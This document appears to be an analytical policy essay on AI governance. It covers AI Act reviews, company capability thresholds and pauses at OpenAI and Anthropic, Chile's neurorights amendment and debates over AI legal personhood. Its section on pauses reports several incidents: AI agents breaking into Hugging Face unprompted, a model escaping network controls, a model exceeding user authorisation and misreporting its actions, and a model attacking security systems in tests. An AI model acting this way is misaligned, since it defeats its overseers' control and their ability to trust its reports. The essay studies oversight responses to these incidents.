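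Legislators can move faster when people have already suffered harm. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators added the ban to a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, about a year before the ban took effect. The same package postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

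The European Commission must also conduct broader reviews. *Article 112*, its copy of the review clause from before those amendments, gives it until August 2028 to report on whether the AI Office has enough powers, and until August 2029 to review the whole Act. If AI developers keep improving their models at the recent pace, several generations will appear before then. All these reviews concern the AI Act itself, and none requires anyone to examine whether human rights law has to change, which was the purpose Muller gave to monitoring.

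### Bodies that watch without a trigger

Several other public bodies assess advanced AI, but nobody has to act on what they find.

| Body | What it assesses | How often it reports | Who receives the result | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to reduce the risks | About once a year, with shorter updates | Governments at international AI summits, and the public | No |
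| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military | Once a year, with briefs on particular subjects | A UN meeting on AI governance | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | What advanced models can do, and how well their safeguards work | No fixed schedule | The British government, developers and often the public | No |
| US Defense Department's AI Futures Steering Committee | How AI might develop into general AI, and how the department should prepare | One report, due by 31 January 2027 | The defence committees of Congress | No |

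The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition, published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early, on little evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm.

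The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but Bengio and his colleagues also worried that AI might acquire a dangerous ability so suddenly that evidence of it would come too late. They noted that some companies and governments were working on early-warning systems, including measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. These triggers can't help with a danger that gives no warning, but they otherwise ease the dilemma because people can argue about how much evidence is enough before anyone knows whom the answer will hurt.

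The experts do not recommend policies. This probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same report, but a minister can accept every finding in it and do nothing. The experts also found that a yearly report was too slow, so they published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. Bengio now also sits on the EU's scientific panel, where the same evidence could support an alert that the AI Office would have to answer if he could persuade 30 colleagues.

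The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The members summarise existing research and do not test models. Their reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The co-chairs can discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, when governments can ask questions but do not have to decide anything.

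The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to an observatory. The British government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test models themselves, sometimes before release, so they can find dangers that no one has published. But the institute is not a regulator and has no power to stop a release. Developers give it access voluntarily, so a company could withdraw that access after an unwelcome result.

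The American committee has the mandate closest to Muller's subject. In a December 2025 defence law, Congress told the Defense Department to set up the committee by April 2026. The committee must study the technologies that could lead to general AI, rival countries' progress and the possible threats, and propose how the department should adopt and oversee such systems. Like Muller, it is therefore asking whether an institution needs to adapt before general AI arrives. But the department wants to use general AI as well as guard against it, and members who found it dangerous might conclude that the United States should build it first.

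## AI companies' capability thresholds and what happened when they were reached

Most public bodies that assess advanced AI cannot make anyone act on their findings. But in policies published since 2023, several developers have described abilities their models did not yet have and promised to apply certain safeguards once a model had them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported reaching some of these capability thresholds, so their actions can be compared with their promises.

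### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, calls such promises if-then commitments. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), he gives their general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. He says their main attraction is that people can agree on a response without agreeing that the danger is near. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one.

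A working commitment needs a specific capability, a test for it, a response promised in advance and someone who can check the result. A promise to secure a model "once it becomes dangerous" doesn't specify a capability, so nobody can test whether the condition has been met. If only the developer can see the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promise.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and it expects 50 groups a year to try. Without safeguards, the model must give each group no more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of success. If safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, the limit rises to 1 in 5,000 for a group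 that gets past them. The company can therefore use its risk threshold to work out the capability threshold at which it needs the safeguards.

Nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack, and Koessler and her colleagues consider a model's capabilities easier to evaluate than its risk. A company that sets only a capability threshold still has to guess the number and skill of attackers, but it may not state that guess in its policy.

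### OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

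In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was already assuming new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

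Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because information about those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

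These results are direct evidence about the danger, unlike the number of training operations used in the EU's threshold. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number, and the expert assessment it has described publicly covered one browser and one operating system.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, trained it to refuse more requests and added monitors that can stop it while it works. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model are meant to catch some of the requests it doesn't refuse. OpenAI began the public release two days after the Critical designation, but reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access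 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI therefore did roughly what it had promised for the release, although it itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient. The promise about development is harder to keep on time, because Astra had presumably spent part of its development under weaker controls before anyone could test its hacking ability. The High and Critical designations came seven months apart, which is long enough for a company to change its procedures but hardly long enough for a parliament to pass a law.

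### Anthropic's weapons threshold and its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

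One threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against model theft.

Anthropic had not established that any of its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biology tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

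Anthropic applied the safeguards although it was uncertain whether the threshold had been reached. This was a sensible precaution, since the company found the burden reasonable. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it acknowledges that its uncertainty gave them little reason to do so.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the tests were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could achieve the higher-level safeguards alone. RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic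 also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic's main argument is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would then set the pace. If three companies each create a 2% chance of a catastrophe, the total risk is about 5.9%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4%. The pause increases the total risk only if the risk from each of the other two rises above about 3%. That could happen if the company that paused had been doing safety research the others relied on, but Anthropic does not estimate the effect.

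The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay. The first applies when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second applies when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

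Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. In a forum discussion of the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The post concedes that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it would pause unilaterally.

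Anthropic announced the change openly, before its models reached the higher levels. But the critics are right that the old pledge gave outsiders little assurance, because the company withdrew it over concern that it might become too burdensome to keep, which is when it was supposed to hold.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic reached the threshold closest to the "recursively self-improving" AGI that worried the EU's experts in 2018. The threshold is met if either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI capabilities improve at double their earlier pace, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If a year's progress used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation, double the pace means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

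Anthropic rewrote this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it at that former pace, the threshold is not met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic argues that whatever is slowing progress might keep cancelling out AI's contribution, so there is no particular reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

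*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In early November, Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it added that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

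A determination based on expectations gives more warning than one based on test scores, which show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, but it is harder to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, and it withheld forecasts that METR had seen. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors learned of the determination because companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares. The public therefore learned more through a law meant to protect shareholders than through the safety policy.

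Anthropic had promised to record and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security research, assess its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. It had also promised to become better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways round its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it did so for its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, five weeks before the determination.

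On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He also postponed initial training of the next model by at least six weeks, to January. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The difference follows the reasoning of version 3.0, in which Anthropic asks more of the whole industry than it will do alone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

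The postponement still went further than the written policy, which did not commit Anthropic to a delay in a close race. It also gave staff time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. So many issues suggest that the company had good reason to wait.

| Threshold | Indicator | Promised response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks: High (February 2026) | Hacking tests | Sufficient safeguards before release | Released with safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened at each later launch |
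| OpenAI, cyberattacks: Critical (September 2026) | Hacking tests and expert-led attacks | Sufficient safeguards during development and before release | Parts of development delayed, then a release with restricted hacking abilities |
| Anthropic, help with known types of chemical and biological weapons (safeguards from May 2025) | Biology tests | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards applied without proof of a crossing |
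| Anthropic, automated AI research (November 2026) | Pace of improvement in AI capabilities | Security research, full records, assessments of models and public reports | One task finished early, others under way; a waiting period and a training delay added |

### What prompted the pauses

OpenAI also stopped or withheld work several times between July and September 2026, and often for reasons other than a capability threshold.

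| Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Some training paused for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| Some work on Astra paused in August | A possible crossing of the Critical threshold |
| Largest planned training run held until 28 August | The breach and the possible crossing |
| Training and evaluation of the strongest models stopped for 11 days in September | An agent's escape from network controls |
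| October release of GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | Behaviour in tests outside the thresholds |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the August decisions, so the two causes are hard to separate completely. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

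OpenAI halted its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training had used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done, though it had not escaped from anything. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

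Capability thresholds are based on what a model could do if someone wanted it to. In the breach, the September escape and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, the problem was what the models did without being asked. In 2025, OpenAI had listed risks of this kind, "undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy", as subjects for research. It set no thresholds for them because they did not yet meet its criteria, one of which was that a risk must be measurable.

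By September 2026, OpenAI could test whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead when they had a tempting way to do so. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests in one setting, while Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on honesty. A good result for one model therefore appears to be weak evidence about its successor, and a company has to repeat such tests for each new model.

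A broad test of behaviour before release has a better chance than a list of capabilities of catching a danger that nobody has listed, because testers may notice something they were not looking for. But the standard is vague. OpenAI has published no score that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the next model will be held to the same standard. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

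OpenAI has since made the process more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These rules apply regardless of a model's scores on hacking or biology.

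### Who measures, and who can move the line

The companies do most of the measurements themselves and decide what the results mean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but neither organization could have blocked the release.

Anthropic promises a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. Its November determination was about future models, so this duty may not apply until one of them exists. METR reviewed the August report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, which shows why reviewers' access matters. But reviewers can only publish their disagreement. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead, and in some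 cases they need the board's approval.

The companies can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic revised its threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons in May, and has changed the one for AI research twice. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering another update in November.

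OpenAI replies that it is making its safeguards stricter. Anthropic maintains that its changes bring the definitions closer to the dangers it had in mind, and that the start of self-improvement has proved hard to define. Anthropic's account has some support. It listed the changes openly, and four months after narrowing the AI research threshold it declared the threshold met anyway, so the revision did not let it avoid that result. People also learn what a threshold should measure as they get closer to it. But a threshold does not really bind a company that can redefine it in the month it would have to respond. The company could reduce the suspicion by delaying any relaxation for, say, a year.

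A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes a more drastic remedy, in which companies imagine the triggers they would have written a few years ago and act as though they had written them. The post suggests that in 2020 people might have agreed to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, and that models have since done such things or come close. The proposal is a useful reminder that people get used to warning signs, but it would be unfair as a rule because someone who writes a trigger today already knows which ones have been met.

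### Laws that make the policies binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to a similar framework.

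These laws let developers set their own thresholds, so a company that promises more runs a greater risk of breaking the law by failing to deliver. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by writing a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

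Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls Anthropic's version weaker than its main policy and complains that it has no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally. He also objects to a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei replied by pointing to costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very strictly, and to its support for SB 53. These are fair evidence of the company's intentions, but Calvin's complaint is about what anyone could enforce if those intentions changed.

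In his post of 30 November, Amodei asked for more than any of these laws provides. Mathur reports that he wants companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and wants testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders to be compulsory. Under his proposal, regulators could then block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

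## Rights proposed ahead of the technology in Chile and the European Parliament

Muller wanted monitors to find out whether human rights had to adapt to AI, but she gave no test for deciding when a technology calls for new law. Most new technology does not call for new law. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the electric can opener, which lets people do an old job faster and leaves the law as it was. In vitro fertilisation did cause legal problems, because it let doctors create human embryos outside the body, which legislators had never had to deal with.

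According to Bennett Moses, people call for legal change for four main reasons:

- People can do something new that may need its own rules, or a ban. Railways endangered workers and the towns they ran through, and gave their owners great economic power.
- Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies. When companies began keeping records on computers, lawyers asked whether stored data counted as "writing" in the law on wills.
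- An existing rule covers too much or too little. A theft law that requires someone to take a physical object misses a thief who copies a file.
- The reason for a rule has disappeared. Victorian Britain made someone walk ahead of every steam vehicle on the road, which made little sense once cars were light and easy to stop.

A judge can often settle a legal uncertainty, and a legislator may be able to close a gap by adding a sentence to a statute. A new constitutional right needs a stronger reason than either of these because it is harder to correct. Bennett Moses notes that nobody needed a law on vehicles running on fixed tracks before rail transport was possible. General AI is a harder case because some people fear that the first serious accident would be too large to learn from.

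The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) that regulators should look at how uses of AI change society, and not only at particular applications or fields of law. Some laboratory advances may affect no one outside the laboratory, and an old technique can become a problem when it gets cheap. For example, police officers could always compare a face with a photograph, but software can do this for a whole crowd, so people may no longer be able to walk down a street unidentified. Rayón-Viña's review of Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, reports a similar warning that regulation fails when it focuses on the object being regulated.

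### Chile's protection of brain activity

In January 2019 Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, met the Chilean senator Guido Girardi to discuss a constitutional amendment, according to the timeline of the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste founded. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) records that Girardi and four other senators introduced the proposal on 7 October 2020. They wanted to protect people's minds amid advances in neurotechnology, devices that record or alter nervous system activity.

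According to Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, the senators started with five new rights: to mental privacy, to personal identity and autonomy, to free will, to fair access to technology that enhances thinking, and to protection from biased algorithms. Congress dropped all five as separate rights, partly because its members found it hard to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts". Nobody in either chamber voted against the shorter text that remained. Belisario and colleagues worry that such broad agreement may have hidden a lack of real debate.

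Chile's official gazette published the amendment on 25 October 2021 (Diario Oficial, 2021). It requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. Legislation must regulate the use of technology on people and especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Most of the amendment is an instruction to Congress to pass a further law, which Congress has not yet done.

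When these rights were proposed, anyone could buy a headset that picked up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, but no such headset could read thoughts. Even supporters of special protection, such as Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, write that reading thoughts and predicting intentions seem more like science fiction or laboratory experiments (*Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*).

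### The judgment against Emotiv

In March 2022 Girardi, who had just left the Senate, received a headset called Insight that he had ordered from Emotiv, a company in San Francisco. He accepted the terms and chose the free licence. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and the licence did not let him export them. He then sued, arguing that hackers might steal the recordings, that someone might link them to him, and that the company might sell them or use them for purposes he had not agreed to. Emotiv replied that these were hypothetical risks common to any online service, that he had consented, and that he could have asked it to delete the recordings but never did.

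The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) ruled for Girardi on 9 August, overturning a lower court's decision. The judges held that when a technology involves something as private as the brain, the state must anticipate its effects, and the competent authority must examine it before anyone sells it. They found that Emotiv had violated the constitutional guarantees of physical and mental integrity and of privacy. They ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the device. They did not grant Girardi's requests that Emotiv stop selling the device and rewrite its privacy policy.

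The German judges in the collider case wanted a reasoned account of how the feared harm could happen, while the Chilean judges did not ask whether hackers were likely to steal the recordings. But the Chilean judges also imposed much less than the woman in Germany had demanded, since a company loses very little by deleting one customer's data.

Emotiv treated anonymised recordings as statistics that it could use freely. In their most precise finding, the judges held that it needed each customer's specific consent to use them for scientific research, and that clicking through the terms of sale was not enough. They took this rule from an existing statute on research with human subjects, not from the amendment.

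The order to assess the device achieved less. Chile's health authorities had already told the courts that Insight did not need their authorisation, and the judgment records this, although Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues report the opposite. In 2024 the public health institute, to which the judges had sent the device, concluded that it was not a medical device because Emotiv did not market it for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* says this put the headset outside the institute's ordinary powers.

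Congress could have given an agency that authority. A bill to implement the amendment has passed the Senate, and a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts, including Yuste, in April 2026. Belisario and colleagues doubted that the bill would revive and warned that it could hurt patients. Its definition of neurotechnology is so broad that it could cover deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic. One critic they cite argues that it would also stop doctors from using brain-computer interfaces with patients who cannot consent. Such an interface may be the only way for someone who is fully conscious but paralysed to communicate.

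### Whether the older rights would have been enough

Chile's constitution already protected privacy and mental integrity, and its data protection law let people demand the deletion of their personal data. Belisario and colleagues therefore call the amendment redundant. They argue that a way to read thoughts would threaten the existing right to privacy but would not create a new right, just as inventing a new weapon does not change the content of the right to life.

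Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues argue that data protection law covers only data that can identify someone, while a brain recording that is anonymous today might be identifiable in ten years. Hospitals had a similar problem with unlabelled tissue samples, which nobody could trace to a person until genetic testing made it possible. The hospitals had already collected the samples without the consent that the law now requires.

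This is a good argument for a rule about brain recordings, but not necessarily for a constitutional one. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues think the court could have treated the recordings as sensitive data under the law at the time. European lawyers had treated genetic data as sensitive before any statute mentioned it.

The critics seem to be right about Girardi's case, since older law could have supported the deletion and did supply the rule on research. The amendment may still matter later because, as the Stanford article points out, it gives information derived from brain activity its own constitutional status. An ordinary majority in Congress cannot remove that status. Yuste called the judgment "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence" in a news report carried by the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences.

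Chile had two of the four problems in Bennett Moses's test. Lawyers were unsure whether brain recordings counted as sensitive data, and the data protection law might not have adequately covered recordings that a company had anonymised. Companies' ability to record brain activity outside hospitals was fairly new but did not obviously need its own law, and the assumption that nobody can observe another person's thoughts still held. An amendment to the data protection law would have dealt with most of this. In 2024 Chile passed a much stricter data protection law, which created a new agency to enforce it and was due to take effect in December 2026.

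### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution drafted by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. Members worried that a robot that learned from experience might injure someone in a way nobody had programmed, leaving the victim unable to show who was at fault. They asked the European Commission to study several solutions, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

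The proposal was mainly about who pays for accidents. The members had not suggested that robots should vote or have a right to life, though many people read it as a plan for robot rights. A company is also a legal person in this sense, since it can own property, sign contracts and owe compensation.

Suppose a delivery robot is legally an electronic person with €50,000 in its account, and it injures a pedestrian, who loses €200,000. If she can claim only from the robot, she bears the remaining €150,000, and the manufacturer pays nothing beyond what it put into the account. The Parliament could have prevented this by requiring insurance of at least €200,000 for every robot. But then she could claim from the insurer, as victims of car accidents do, and the robot would not need to be a legal person.

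In April 2018, 156 specialists in law, robotics and ethics from 14 European countries published an open letter against the European Parliament's idea of legal personhood for robots. They said it was possible to prove who was liable for a robot's actions. They also thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction and sensational news. A few months earlier, Saudi Arabia had announced citizenship for Sophia, a talking robot with a human-looking face. Under the legal models the specialists examined, a robot with the status of a human being would have rights to dignity and citizenship, and one with the status of a company would still need people to direct it.

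The point about dignity is weak, because a legislature can give something the capacity to pay compensation without giving it anything else. The point about companies is stronger, because the people who run a company can lose their money or their jobs if it causes harm, so making it liable affects how they behave. A robot with a bank account has no such reason to be careful, and its manufacturer has less reason to be careful if the robot pays.

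The Commission never proposed the status, and Parliament abandoned it in October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for AI adopted by 626 votes to 25. Members wrote that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". They wanted operators of high-risk systems to pay for damage even when they were not at fault. This would solve the problem raised in 2017, that victims might be unable to prove fault, without creating a new kind of legal person.

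In a Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. When he claimed the money, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal applied the ordinary rule that a company must take care that what it tells customers is accurate, and needed no new statute. The case supports the view, which Dickinson defends for technology in general, that judge-made law already contains the most useful tools.

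The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were a more serious example, because nobody had told them to attack it, but investigators could still trace them to OpenAI. The difficult case would be an AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers until nobody could tell who was running it. Even then, making it a legal person would help its victims only if it had money that a court could reach.

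### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have also acted early, but to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's provision also rules out personhood for animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", which blocks the kind of law that has made some rivers elsewhere legal persons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post, counts bills in twelve states and lists Tennessee as the fourth to pass one. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

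Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wanted to "get ahead of the game" and stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents, such as those involving self-driving cars. Maynard worries that AI personhood would leave nobody liable, while the Parliament worried that this would happen without it. His worry has better support because Air Canada did try to blame its AI, though that defence failed without a ban on AI personhood.

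Some of the bills also declare what AI is. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* describes a bill that would classify AI systems as "nonsentient entities" and prevent them from owning property, running companies or marrying. The marriage ban has a practical rationale, because a spouse can gain power over someone's money and medical care. The same article cites a survey in which 16% of users had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient. The declaration about sentience is harder to defend, because a legislature cannot make a scientific claim true by voting for it. A legislature can decide who may own property without ruling on sentience, since legal personhood does not depend on it and companies are already legal persons.

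A later majority can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently. But repeal would need supporters, and if an AI system turned out to be able to suffer, it could not vote or sue, and the companies that owned it might prefer to keep the law. A state could lower this risk by confining its law to liability and property, and by setting a date on which legislators must review it.

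### The costs of moving early and of waiting

| | Chile's amendment | Electronic persons |
|---|---|---|
| How close the technology was | Headsets that recorded brain activity were on sale, but could not read thoughts | Robots could learn, but people still built, owned and ran all of them |
| How to reverse the change | Four-sevenths of the members of each chamber must agree | It never became law, and a new resolution was enough |
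| Who stood to gain | Buyers of headsets, and campaigners who wanted a precedent | Manufacturers, if victims could claim only from the robot |
| What happened in a real case | A court ordered deletion, but the health institute found the device outside its ordinary powers | A tribunal applied ordinary law and made the company pay |

The European Parliament misjudged the technology more than Chile's senators did, but its mistake had smaller consequences because it had only asked for a study. Its members learned from the criticism and changed their minds within four years. Chile's senators were responding to a problem that was closer to being real, but they put their response in the constitution, which is difficult to revise.

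One drawback of creating rights ahead of the technology is rights inflation, or recognising so many rights that calling something a right counts for less. Chile came close to this with its five proposed rights. A right of fair access to thinking aids would have obliged the state to share out a technology that hardly existed, and courts might then have had to explain why the state could delay this right but not others.

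The amendment's vagueness is a more lasting problem. Almost everything a person does involves brain activity, so the phrase can cover very little or almost everything. In July 2026 a committee of Chile's lower house gave its first approval to three bills on children's use of social media, and one of them relies on the constitutional protection of brain activity, according to CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?*. The senators had been thinking of devices that read or alter the brain. Supporters could say this new use shows that the amendment adapts well to new dangers, but a company designing an app in 2021 could not have guessed that the amendment might apply to it.

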